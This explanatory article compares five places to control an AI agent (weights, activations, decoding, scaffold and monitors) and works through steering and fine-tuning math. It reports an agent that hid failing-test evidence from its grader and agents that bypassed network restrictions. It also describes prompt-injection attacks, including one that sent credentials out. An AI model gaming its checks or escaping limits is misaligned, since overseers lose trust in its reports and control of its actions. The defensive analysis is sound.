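# Choosing Where to Intervene in an AI System: Weights, Activations, Decoding, Scaffolding and Monitors

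## How a language model's output is produced and where it can be changed

A large language model takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text comes next. Developers increasingly use these models to build agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by reading files, running commands and calling other software. A developer can change or check an agent's behaviour at five places in the system, called control points. They can retrain the model (changing its weights), alter its internal values as it runs (the activations), restrict how its output is chosen (decoding), rebuild the software and permissions around it (the scaffold), or set a separate program to watch it (the monitor).

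### A coding agent with one firm rule

Suppose a software company's engineers work with a coding agent. The agent can edit the company's code, run commands, query a database of customer records and access the internet to install packages. It needs the database because some bugs appear only on real accounts. The company's one firm rule is that the agent must never send customer records outside the company network.

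Anthropic's engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attack, and the rule could fail in any of these ways. An engineer might tell the agent to email a customer list to a contractor. The model might upload an error log full of names to a public debugging site without being asked. Or a stranger's bug report might contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material an agent reads that the agent may follow as if its user had given it. In a similar internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a prompt that looked routine but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

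The example also assumes that the company runs the model on its own machines. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally runs on the user's computer and sends the conversation so far to a server over the internet each time it needs output from the model, though a user can point it at another server (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). With an outside provider, customer records would leave the company's network as soon as the agent had read them. Hosting the model also gives the company access to its weights and internal values, which a customer renting a model usually lacks.

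### One step of the agent, from request to action

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to find out why invoices fail for some customers. Before the model runs, the scaffold assembles a text much longer than the engineer's question. The scaffold is the software around a model: its instructions, memory, tools, permissions and execution environment. Many developers call it a harness, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails around a model. In Codex, according to Bolin, this text includes a system message, definitions of the available tools, the developer's instructions, a description of the agent's permissions and the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each item has a role. From highest to lowest rank, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant, which is the label for the model's own earlier output. The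 system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

The model receives all of this as one sequence. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that tool definitions go into the system message in a syntax familiar from the model's training, and OpenAI's format for its open-weight gpt-oss models separates messages with special markers within the same text. The company's rule and a stranger's bug report therefore arrive together, kept apart by the markers and whatever tendency to respect them the model learned in training.

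The software then splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads. A token may be a word or a fragment of one: Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note that one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, two components compute something and add the result to the vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

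$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, and each $\Delta$ is what a component adds. The running total is the residual stream. In Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), there are 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 numbers.

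The equation also shows the difference between weights and activations. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. In the equation, they determine each $\Delta$ for a given $h_{\ell-1}$. Developers set the weights by training the model on a very large body of text, then usually adjust them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Once trained, the weights stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the temporary values, such as $h_\ell$, that the model computes while processing a particular input.

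*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds its output back, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The paper analyzes only toy models of one or two layers in detail, but large models have the same additive design. Editing activations can work because a vector that a developer adds at a middle layer passes to later layers along with everything the model has computed itself.

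Attention can look back but never forward, so only the last position has access to the whole input, and the model's next token comes from there. After the final layer $L$, the model converts that position's vector into logits, the scores it gives every possible next token before one is chosen:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN rescales the vector, $W_U$ is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities that sum to one. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

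Decoding is the procedure that turns logits into chosen tokens, including sampling settings and constraints. It can take the highest-scoring token or sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. It can also change the logits first. If a decoding rule subtracts 2 from the first logit in the example, that token's probability falls from 67% to 21%, although the weights and activations that produced the logit are unchanged. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

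In the invoice case, the tokens might spell out a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, here a database query. The request is only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own and that other code has to carry out the operation. The scaffold runs the query, adds the result to the prompt, and calls the model again. Bolin says this loop continues until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

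By the second pass, the prompt contains customer records. If the model now produces a request to upload them somewhere, the records leave the network only when the scaffold carries out the request. *Agentao* (Jin, 2026) presents a complete agent runtime built around separating the actions a model proposes from the actions its host authorises. This design provides a definite place to put a permission check, though Jin claims no formal safety guarantee for it.

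### The five control points

The simplest way to tell the control points apart is to ask what each one writes to or reads.

| Control point | What it writes to or reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Writes to the stored numbers that every request uses | Fine-tuning on examples of refusals |
| Activations | Writes to the model's internal values during a run | Adding a steering vector at one layer |
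| Decoding | Writes to the logits, or to the rule that picks a token from them | Forbidding certain tokens |
| Scaffold | Writes the text the model receives, and sets what its tool calls can do | A system prompt; a blocked network connection |
| Monitor | Reads input, activations, reasoning or actions, and can flag or block them | A classifier that checks each tool call |

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. A monitor is separate from the model and does not change its computation, so if a monitor blocks an upload, the model has still produced the upload request.

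Not everyone would sort methods by location. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) defines adaptation as any systematic method that reliably modifies a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, and treats the mechanism as "secondary to the functional outcome". That view is reasonable for a developer who wants a change of tone and has no opponent. It suits the customer-records rule less well, because two controls that normally have the same effect can differ in who can switch them off. The paper still uses location in its practical advice, recommending changing the weights for global and lasting effects, the prompt for quick and exploratory ones, and the activations for local or temporary ones.

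### IBM's taxonomy of steering

The most explicit classification by location comes from AISteer360, an open-source toolkit from IBM Research. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, divide methods according to where in the model the intervention occurs. The starting point, in IBM's notation, is an unmodified model:

$$y \sim p_\theta(x)$$

In the expression $y \sim p_\theta(x)$, $x$ is the prompt, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability distribution over outputs that the weights give for that prompt. The symbol $\sim$ means that the output $y$ is sampled from this distribution. Each kind of control changes a different part of the expression. IBM's *Steering Controls* adds conditions on how long the change lasts and what access it needs.

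| Kind of control | Notation | What changes | Persistence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $y \sim p_\theta(\sigma(x))$ | A function $\sigma$ rewrites the prompt | Ends when the developer removes $\sigma$ | None to the model's internals |
| Structural | $y \sim p_{\theta'}(x)$ | New weights $\theta'$, or extra modules | Stays in the saved model | Weights, and typically gradients |
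| State | $y \sim p_\theta^a(x)$ | Activations or attention, during the run | Ends when the developer removes the hooks | Internal states |
| Output | $y \sim d(p_\theta)(x)$ | A function $d$ alters decoding | Ends when ordinary decoding resumes | Logits or token probabilities, sometimes internal states |

A hook is code that runs at a chosen point inside the model and can change the values passing through. (The paper uses $p_\theta^h$, with $h$ for hooks, where the documentation uses $p_\theta^a$.) Gradients are the quantities a training procedure uses to determine which way to adjust each weight. As an example of state control, Miehling and colleagues computed a direction associated with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, and subtracted it at layer 15 of a small Llama 2 chat model. Without the hook, the model agreed with a user who introduced herself as a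 prominent researcher, but with the hook it gave a more balanced answer to the same question.

Structural control corresponds to the weights, state control to the activations and output control to decoding. Input control is one part of the scaffold. The persistence column matters for the company in the example because only structural control remains when someone takes the saved weights and runs them elsewhere. The saved weights don't include the prompt, the hooks or the decoding rules.

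The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. IBM lists soft prompts, learned vectors placed in front of the input, as structural control, whereas Ostermann and colleagues describe them as leaving the model's weights unmodified. Both descriptions are accurate, since IBM's definition of structural control also covers additions to the network. IBM's toolkit can also combine several kinds of control, which it applies in a fixed order. Miehling and colleagues combined a state control with an output control on a small Qwen model and found that the pair could balance truthful and informative answers better than either alone. They add that researchers do not yet understand well how much each intervention contributes to the final output.

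For an agent, the larger gap is that the notation ends at $y$. A chatbot's output is the end of the matter, but an agent's output may be a request to do something, and the result feeds into the next prompt. Two more lines describe the loop:

$$r_t = E(y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t \oplus y_t \oplus r_t$$

$E$ is whatever the scaffold does with the output at step $t$, $r_t$ is the result, and $\oplus$ joins the texts together. All four of IBM's controls act before $E$. A permission that blocks outside connections changes $E$ itself, so the taxonomy doesn't cover it. The taxonomy also doesn't cover a monitor, which reads $x_t$, $y_t$ or the activations and outputs a verdict. These omissions reflect the scope of AISteer360, which is a toolkit for steering models, but they leave out the stage at which customer records would cross the company's boundary.

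Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and warns that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can leave even a well-trained model exposed. Ostermann and colleagues, who argue for steering, also say developers should embed it in broader systems of verification, monitoring and constraint enforcement.

### Borderline cases

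A system prompt belongs to the scaffold, because a developer changes it by editing the software around the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* instead groups system prompts with training, classifiers and probes as defences of the model, because all of them shape what an agent tends to do, while limits on the environment set what it can reach. The scaffold contains both kinds of control. In Codex, the scaffold inserts a message describing the sandbox, the enclosure that restricts commands, and the sandbox itself is a separate mechanism. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. For the company in the example, a sentence in the prompt forbidding uploads and a firewall that blocks them are both scaffold controls, but only the firewall still works when the model's output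 doesn't comply with the prompt.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates, for example, whether the model is processing personal data. It counts as a monitor because it reads the activations without changing them. Lincroft and colleagues make the same distinction between observational techniques, which read a model's internal state, and interventional ones, which modify it and measure the effect. In one of their interventional demonstrations, a model given "The Colosseum is in the city of" predicts "Rome", but after the user copies in a single activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, it predicts "Paris". Probes and interventions can also be combined. AISteer360 allows for a gate that controls whether a steering vector applies at each step, and if a probe operates the gate, the monitor's output determines when the activations are edited.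 Such a control can fail because the probe misses a case or because the vector has too little effect.

If a developer saves a steering vector into the weights, the intervention counts as a change to the weights, even when the arithmetic is the same as adding the vector to the activations with a hook, because removing the hook no longer undoes it.

A classifier that reweights tokens is the hardest control to categorize by appearance. The IBM Research article *Lightweight tools for ‘steering’ LLMs down the right path* describes an output control method called self-disciplined autoregressive sampling, which steers a model's output away from toxic language token by token. A method like this evaluates text, as a monitor does, and may need the model's internal states to do so. But it is a decoding control because it acts by changing the probability of the next token. If the same classifier instead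 read a finished tool call and stopped the scaffold from running it, it would be a monitor.

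## What robustness, bypassability, auditability and cost mean for a control

Whether the company in the example should rely on a control depends on four criteria, not just on where the control acts. Robustness is how well a control keeps its effect when inputs, tasks or conditions change without anyone trying to defeat it. Bypassability is how easily someone, or the model itself, can avoid or remove a control with the access they have. Auditability is how well an outsider can establish what a control does, whether it was active and what it did. Cost includes building and running the control, the useful work it prevents and the time it takes to repair. An intervention can also have side effects, which are changes in behaviour other than the intended one. A side effect that makes the model less useful counts as a cost.

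Security researchers often use "robustness" to also mean resistance to attackers, but a control can work reliably on new inputs and still be easy for an attacker to remove. Suppose the company fine-tunes its model to refuse to send customer records outside the network. If the training goes well, the refusal also holds for requests in French and for tools absent from the training examples. But anyone who copies the model file can train the refusal away or suppress it while the model runs. Ostermann and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers controlled refusal through a few directions in the activations, and the effects carried over to new prompts and languages.

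A control can also be hard to bypass and nearly impossible to inspect. Anthropic first ran its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside a sealed virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to Anthropic's containment article, the isolation that contained the agent also prevented customers' security software from monitoring it. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, though Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. The logs may also fail to reveal an attack, because after a successful prompt injection they may show only an authorized call that succeeded.

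Users find it even harder to audit a control if they don't know it exists. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to limit the model's help with frontier AI development in a narrow set of cases without telling users, through methods such as prompt modification and steering vectors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after strong objections, and users now see a switch to an older model instead. Under the original plan, a user who got a poor answer could not have told whether the model was incapable or Anthropic had intervened.

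### Who can reach each control

A control's bypassability depends on what access a person has to the system. Many customers use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers.

| Who | What they can normally change | What still constrains them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hosting the model | All five control points | Checks that colleagues or outsiders enforce |
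| API customer | System prompt, tools, the rest of their own scaffold, some sampling settings | The provider's weights, activation edits and monitors |
| Ordinary user of a product | Messages, files, sometimes approval of the agent's actions | All of the provider's controls and the product's scaffold |
| Holder of downloaded weights | Weights, activations, decoding and scaffold | Trained behaviour, until they remove it |
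| The model itself | The text it produces and whatever its tools can alter | Anything its tools cannot reach |

The stranger who plants a prompt injection in a bug report has less access than anyone listed in the table. The attack works by getting the agent to use its own access on the stranger's behalf.

A fix at one control point may therefore protect only some of the people who use a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the report published with their release, described some regressions in how the models responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product. API customers write their own system prompts, so that update does not reach them. Providers also deliberately vary controls by customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains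 that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

It is easy to underestimate what a model can reach. While monitoring internal use of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found attempts to get around a network restriction, some of which succeeded, in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In another case, a separate model acted as a grader and kept sending the agent back to work while tests were failing. The developers had put the grader's script where the agent could read it. The agent opened the script and devised a way to keep evidence of the failures out of the part of the transcript that the grader read.

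### What a model tends to do and what it is able to do

Fine-tuning, steering vectors and system prompts change what a model tends to do, such as how often it requests an upload, while a firewall limits what it can do. A decoding rule falls in between because it can make a particular token impossible but still leaves the model other ways to express the same thing.

Anthropic's tests of simulated influence campaigns illustrate how much a model's tendency to do a harmful task can differ from its ability to do it. To measure ability without interference from refusals, Anthropic used "helpful-only" variants, which receive less training to avoid harm. In a simulated campaign to depress turnout for a candidate, the helpful-only Opus 4.8 met 73.3% of the success criteria on average, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.7. The fully trained versions refused essentially from the first turn. This suggests that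 the extra training mostly suppresses the behaviour without removing the skill, though it does not prove that the released models retain all of the ability, because their weights differ from those of the variants.

Tendency and ability can also move in opposite directions. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that the new model was better at finding software vulnerabilities but showed a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. Sandbox builders still have to plan for its greater ability to find vulnerabilities.

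### How likely a failure is and how much damage it does

Anthropic's containment article divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access.

Suppose the coding agent can read 200,000 customer records and leaks everything it can read in 0.1% of tasks. The expected loss is 200 records per task. Training that halves the failure rate reduces this to 100. If the company instead lets the agent read only the one account under investigation, the expected loss falls to 0.001 records without any improvement in the model. The worst case also falls from 200,000 records to one, which probably matters more, since a company might recover from many tiny leaks but not from one that exposes every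 customer. However, the agent can no longer find bugs that only show up when it compares accounts.

### What repeated tries do to a small failure rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, the formula gives 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000, but measured rates can differ. Anthropic reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. After 100 adaptive attempts, which the attacker refines in response to the results, the rate was 6.0% when the model reasoned at length before acting and 4.8% when it did not, according to Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8.

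Rounding could account for the gap between 9.5% and 5 to 6%, so the gap does not show that the attempts were dependent. A rate of 0.06% also rounds to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at 0.06% give 5.8%. Anthropic adds that measurements on this benchmark are noisy at such low rates.

The card's other tests are more informative. They used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks over time. The table compares the formula's predictions with the measured results for Opus 4.7 when it reasoned at length and had no additional safeguards.

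| Test | Success on one attempt | 200 attempts, if independent | 200 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 2.34% | 99% | 60.0% |
| Computer use, 14 test cases | 0.46% | 60% | 7.1% |

In the computer-use test, the 7.1% figure represents one case out of 14, and the other 13 withstood all 200 attempts. The single-attempt figure is an average over cases that differ greatly in vulnerability, and further attempts help the attacker only in the vulnerable ones. The same pattern appeared in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, for which The Decoder reported success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100.

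The average understates the risk for some companies. In the one vulnerable computer-use case, about 6.4% of attempts succeeded, which is 14 times the average. A company with a similar set-up would almost certainly see at least one attack succeed within 200 attempts, and an attacker who can choose among targets will look for such a company.

The 0.1% figure also doesn't cover every kind of attack. The system card describes attacks selected from a pool that people had developed against earlier models, and it reports its adaptive tests separately, although Anthropic's containment article calls the 100 attempts adaptive. The benchmark covers only instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. In the internal exercise with the cloud credentials, where the instruction came through the user, the agent almost always complied.

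Many developers do not publish enough for an outsider to make these comparisons. Of the four that VentureBeat compared in 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta), only Anthropic showed how the success rate of attacks rises with repeated attempts.

### Four kinds of cost

Set-up cost varies widely even within one control point. A steering vector computed from contrasting examples needs roughly 80 to 100 pairs, according to research collected by Ostermann and colleagues. Steering with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, can require training that network on billions of data points. Running cost is whatever the control adds to each request or session, such as a classifier's computation or the time a virtual machine takes to start.

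A control can also make a system less useful, which is harder to see in a budget. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. Anthropic reports that the classifier misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If these false alarms are independent, a task with 100 harmless commands has about a 33% chance of being interrupted at least once.

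Developers sometimes accept a control that is easier to bypass in order to reduce false alarms, and sometimes do the reverse. With safeguards on and the models reasoning at length, Shade's single-attempt success rate in coding was 2.09% against Opus 4.8 and 0.43% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic still judged Opus 4.8, the newer model, to be the better compromise between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, describes the opposite choice, a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) while the company works to reduce false alarms.

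Time to repair is how long people stay exposed after someone finds a fault. It can differ greatly between control points. In the case of the claude.ai regressions, Anthropic could update the system prompt immediately but left the fix in training for future releases. A monitor can also be quick to repair. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic brought the model back at the start of July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure applies to the known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

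### The eight criteria of Ostermann and colleagues

Ostermann and colleagues propose a different list of properties for comparing ways to adapt a model. In their ratings, a plus means published work commonly demonstrates the property, a minus means it systematically reports a limitation or drawback, and a zero means the evidence is mixed, thin or heavily task-dependent. They rate three kinds of steering, which take their directions from differences between contrasting examples, from optimization, or from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features.

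| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | Steering: difference | Steering: optimized | Steering: dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stable results on similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalization: works in settings absent from training | 0 | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity: leaves other behaviour alone | 0 | − | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | + | 0 | − |
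| Composability: combines well with other changes | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability: easy to apply and evaluate | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility: easy to undo | + | − | + | + | + |

The ratings summarize other people's experiments, and the paper calls them "indicative rather than definitive". They still show a trade-off. Full fine-tuning gets pluses only for reliability and generalization, which together come close to robustness, and it does badly on everything else. It gets a minus for reversibility, but LoRA, which also changes the weights by training a small removable addition to them, gets a plus.

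The paper has no criterion for bypassability because it considers a developer who wants to adapt a model, with no opponent trying to undo the change. It warns that steering could circumvent behaviour instilled by training, and that changes applied as a model runs make it harder to establish who is accountable, but it doesn't turn either warning into a criterion. It treats reversibility only as an advantage, which is fair as long as the developer is the one who reverses the change. If the company runs a steering hook on its own server, only its engineers can remove it, but if it publishes the model with the hook, anyone who downloads the model can delete it. The rating for reversibility is a plus in both cases.

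## When the same change can be made in the weights, the activations or the sampling

A developer can get the same outputs from two different control points in several ways. One is to save a steering vector into the weights. Sampling several answers and keeping the best can also do much of what training does, and a prompt can act like a steering vector.

### A constant steering vector is a change of bias

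Much of the work inside a layer consists of steps of the form $Wx + b$. The vector $x$ comes in, $W$ is a table of weights, and $b$ is the bias, a list of numbers that the model adds whatever the input. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, observe that steering such a step amounts to changing its bias:

$$Wx + b + m v = Wx + (b + m v)$$

The left side describes a hook that adds the direction $v$ with strength $m$, while the right side describes a model with a different bias and no hook.

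Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 4,096, and that moving an activation along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ makes answers more verbose. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = (0, 1)$$

For the input $(2, 1)$ the step gives $(2, 4)$. A hook with $m = 5$ adds $(3, 4)$, which makes $(5, 8)$. If the developer instead changes the bias to $(3, 5)$, the step gives $(5, 8)$ without a hook. The two methods give the same result for every other input too. For example, both turn $(0, 2)$ into $(3, 7)$.

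Developers can absorb a constant offset into the bias, which is part of the saved model. Llama models have no bias terms at the usual points, so a developer would first have to add one. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes a constant offset as impossible to absorb into the weights. That is true of the matrix $W$ but not of the bias, because a matrix turns an input of zero into zero, while the hook would still add $(3, 4)$.

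The equivalence also requires adding the same vector at every token of every request. Unlike a plain bias, a hook can act on just a few tokens, or only when a probe detects something.

Developers can also weaken a behaviour by removing a direction altogether. If $d$ has length one, removing it turns $h$ into $h - d(d^\top h)$. In the example, $(2, 4)$ has a component of 4.4 along the verbosity direction, and removing it leaves $(-0.64, 0.48)$. The developer can build this operation into the matrix by replacing $W$ with $W - dd^\top W$ and treating the bias in the same way, which adds no computation when the model runs.

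LoRA lies between a steering vector and full fine-tuning. In its smallest form, it adds a matrix $v a^\top$ to $W$, which shifts the output by $v(a \cdot x)$. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes this as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (2, 1)$, the input $(2, 1)$ gets the same shift as before, $(3, 4)$, but $(0, 2)$ gets only $(1.2, 1.6)$. Training can therefore determine when the adapter makes an answer longer, as well as how.

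Some trained adapters do little more than add a steering vector to the activations. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined what a LoRA adapter added to the activations at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of additions lay along the same line, sometimes pointing in opposite directions. Although fine-tuning had changed the weights, its effect at that layer was to add a single direction, in some cases only when a condition was met.

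The forms differ greatly in how many values they use. By the formulas of Xu and colleagues, retraining one square matrix that acts on vectors of 4,096 numbers adjusts about 16.8 million values. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 (a sum of eight of the small matrices above) has 65,536 values, and a steering vector has 4,096.

### Side effects carry over too

If a steering vector and a weight edit do the same thing, moving the change into the weights should not remove its side effects. Xu and colleagues tested this on a Gemma model and a Qwen model, using steering vectors, LoRA and direct edits to one layer's weights. They gave each model pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. They used the relative probability of the two answers to measure the model's preference for the concept, and their combined probability to measure its ability to produce a sensible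 answer, which the paper calls utility.

All three forms gave similarly shaped curves. As the researchers increased the strength, preference rose steadily and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the change grew in either direction. The weight edits covered a single layer, so these results are not evidence that fine-tuning a whole model has the same side effects as steering it. They do suggest that if a steering vector is too damaging, saving it as a weight edit of the same size won't fix the problem.

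Translation in the other direction, from trained weights to a steering vector, loses more. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, trained adapters for three harmless styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They multiplied each adapter's weight change by a number $s$, so that $s = 0$ gives the original model and $s = 1$ the adapted one. They calculated how fast a layer's activations change with $s$ at $s = 0$, and averaged this over many prompts to get a vector. The vector can be inaccurate because the activations may not change linearly as $s$ grows, or may change differently for different prompts, which an average cannot reproduce.

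With the best version of this method, the models showed the requested styles 46.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% when the researchers combined the adapters in the weights. The comparison somewhat favors the adapters, because they acted at every layer and the steering vectors acted at only one. Results also varied a lot between models, from 64.7% on a small Qwen model to 32.0% on a small Gemma model, where the analogy style almost never appeared.

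### How closely steering can match fine-tuning

In principle, steering could copy any fine-tuned model exactly. A developer would run the base and fine-tuned models on the same input, subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and add the difference to the base model at each layer. This requires already having the fine-tuned model, so the practical question is how well a small learned edit can approximate the difference. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) answer it first with calculus and then with experiments in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*.

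Take a layer's feed-forward network in its simplest form, $y = W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function applied to each number. For small changes, steering the network's input by $\Delta h$ changes its output by roughly

$$\Delta y_{\text{steer}} \approx W_2\left[\phi'(W_1 h) \odot (W_1\,\Delta h)\right]$$

while fine-tuning both tables of weights changes it by roughly

$$\Delta y_{\text{tune}} \approx (\Delta W_2)\,\phi(W_1 h) + W_2\left[\phi'(W_1 h) \odot (\Delta W_1\,h)\right]$$

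Here $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The bracketed parts have the same form, but fine-tuning has the additional term $(\Delta W_2)\,\phi(W_1 h)$. Steering the input can't supply this term, because anything the developer adds still passes through the old $W_2$. For example, if $W_2$ writes only to the first number of the output, no change to the input will alter the second number, but fine-tuning can alter it by changing $W_2$. The gated networks in Llama, Gemma and Qwen have a corresponding extra term.

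Steering the feed-forward network's output avoids this obstacle but leaves another. A learned edit computes its shift from the activations at the point where it is applied, and the feed-forward output is only part of what a layer passes on. In a small Llama model, that output accounted for 40 to 70% of the size of the whole block's output. Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the block, once the model has added everything back into the residual stream, so that the shift also depends on the contributions of attention and earlier layers. For a constant vector, the move would make no difference, since adding it just before or just after that sum gives the same total.

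On average across six reasoning benchmarks, the post-block edits came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. Individual gaps were sometimes larger, up to 3.1 points on a task with long nested lists. These edits were small learned functions at every layer. When Adila and colleagues replaced each function with a single constant vector, which a bias could reproduce, the average shortfall grew to between 1.7 and 4.7 points depending on the model, which is still surprisingly close to fine-tuning.

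The same paper proves that each method can make changes that the other can't. Consider a block that calculates $x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Fine-tuning the network's output weights can rescale $F(x)$ but not the first $x$, while linear steering after the block rescales the whole sum. Neither method alone can produce $2x + F(x)$.

| Version of the block | Output for $x = 1$ | Output for $x = -1$ |
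|---|---|---|
| Original: $x + F(x)$ | 2 | −1 |
| Needed: $2x + F(x)$ | 3 | −2 |
| Fine-tuned: $x + \alpha F(x)$ | $1 + \alpha$ | −1 for every $\alpha$ |
| Steered: $\beta\,(x + F(x))$ | $2\beta$ | $-\beta$ |
| Both: $2\,(x + 0.5F(x))$ | 3 | −2 |

Fine-tuning cannot change the output for $-1$. Steering can get either output right but not both, because the first output is always $-2$ times the second. Combining the two methods gets both outputs right. The proof covers one block with linear steering and a fixed $F$. A real model has many layers, so it may not be limited in this way.

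When Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter and a steering edit together, both learned largely the same change, so the pair sometimes did worse than one alone. Constraining them to perpendicular directions helped in several cases. On school mathematics problems with a Gemma model, LoRA alone scored 22.6%, steering alone 21.6%, and the constrained pair 24.4%. But on one commonsense test with a small Llama model, a larger LoRA adapter beat the pair by five points. The researchers caution that their theory holds only for small changes, and they did not study side effects in any depth.

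### Training and sampling can aim at the same distribution

Weights and decoding overlap for a different reason. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, in which a reward $r(x, y)$ scores each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The new model $\pi$ should then maximise

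$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, credit Korbak and colleagues with the observation that this problem has an exact solution:

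$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To check the solution, solve this equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

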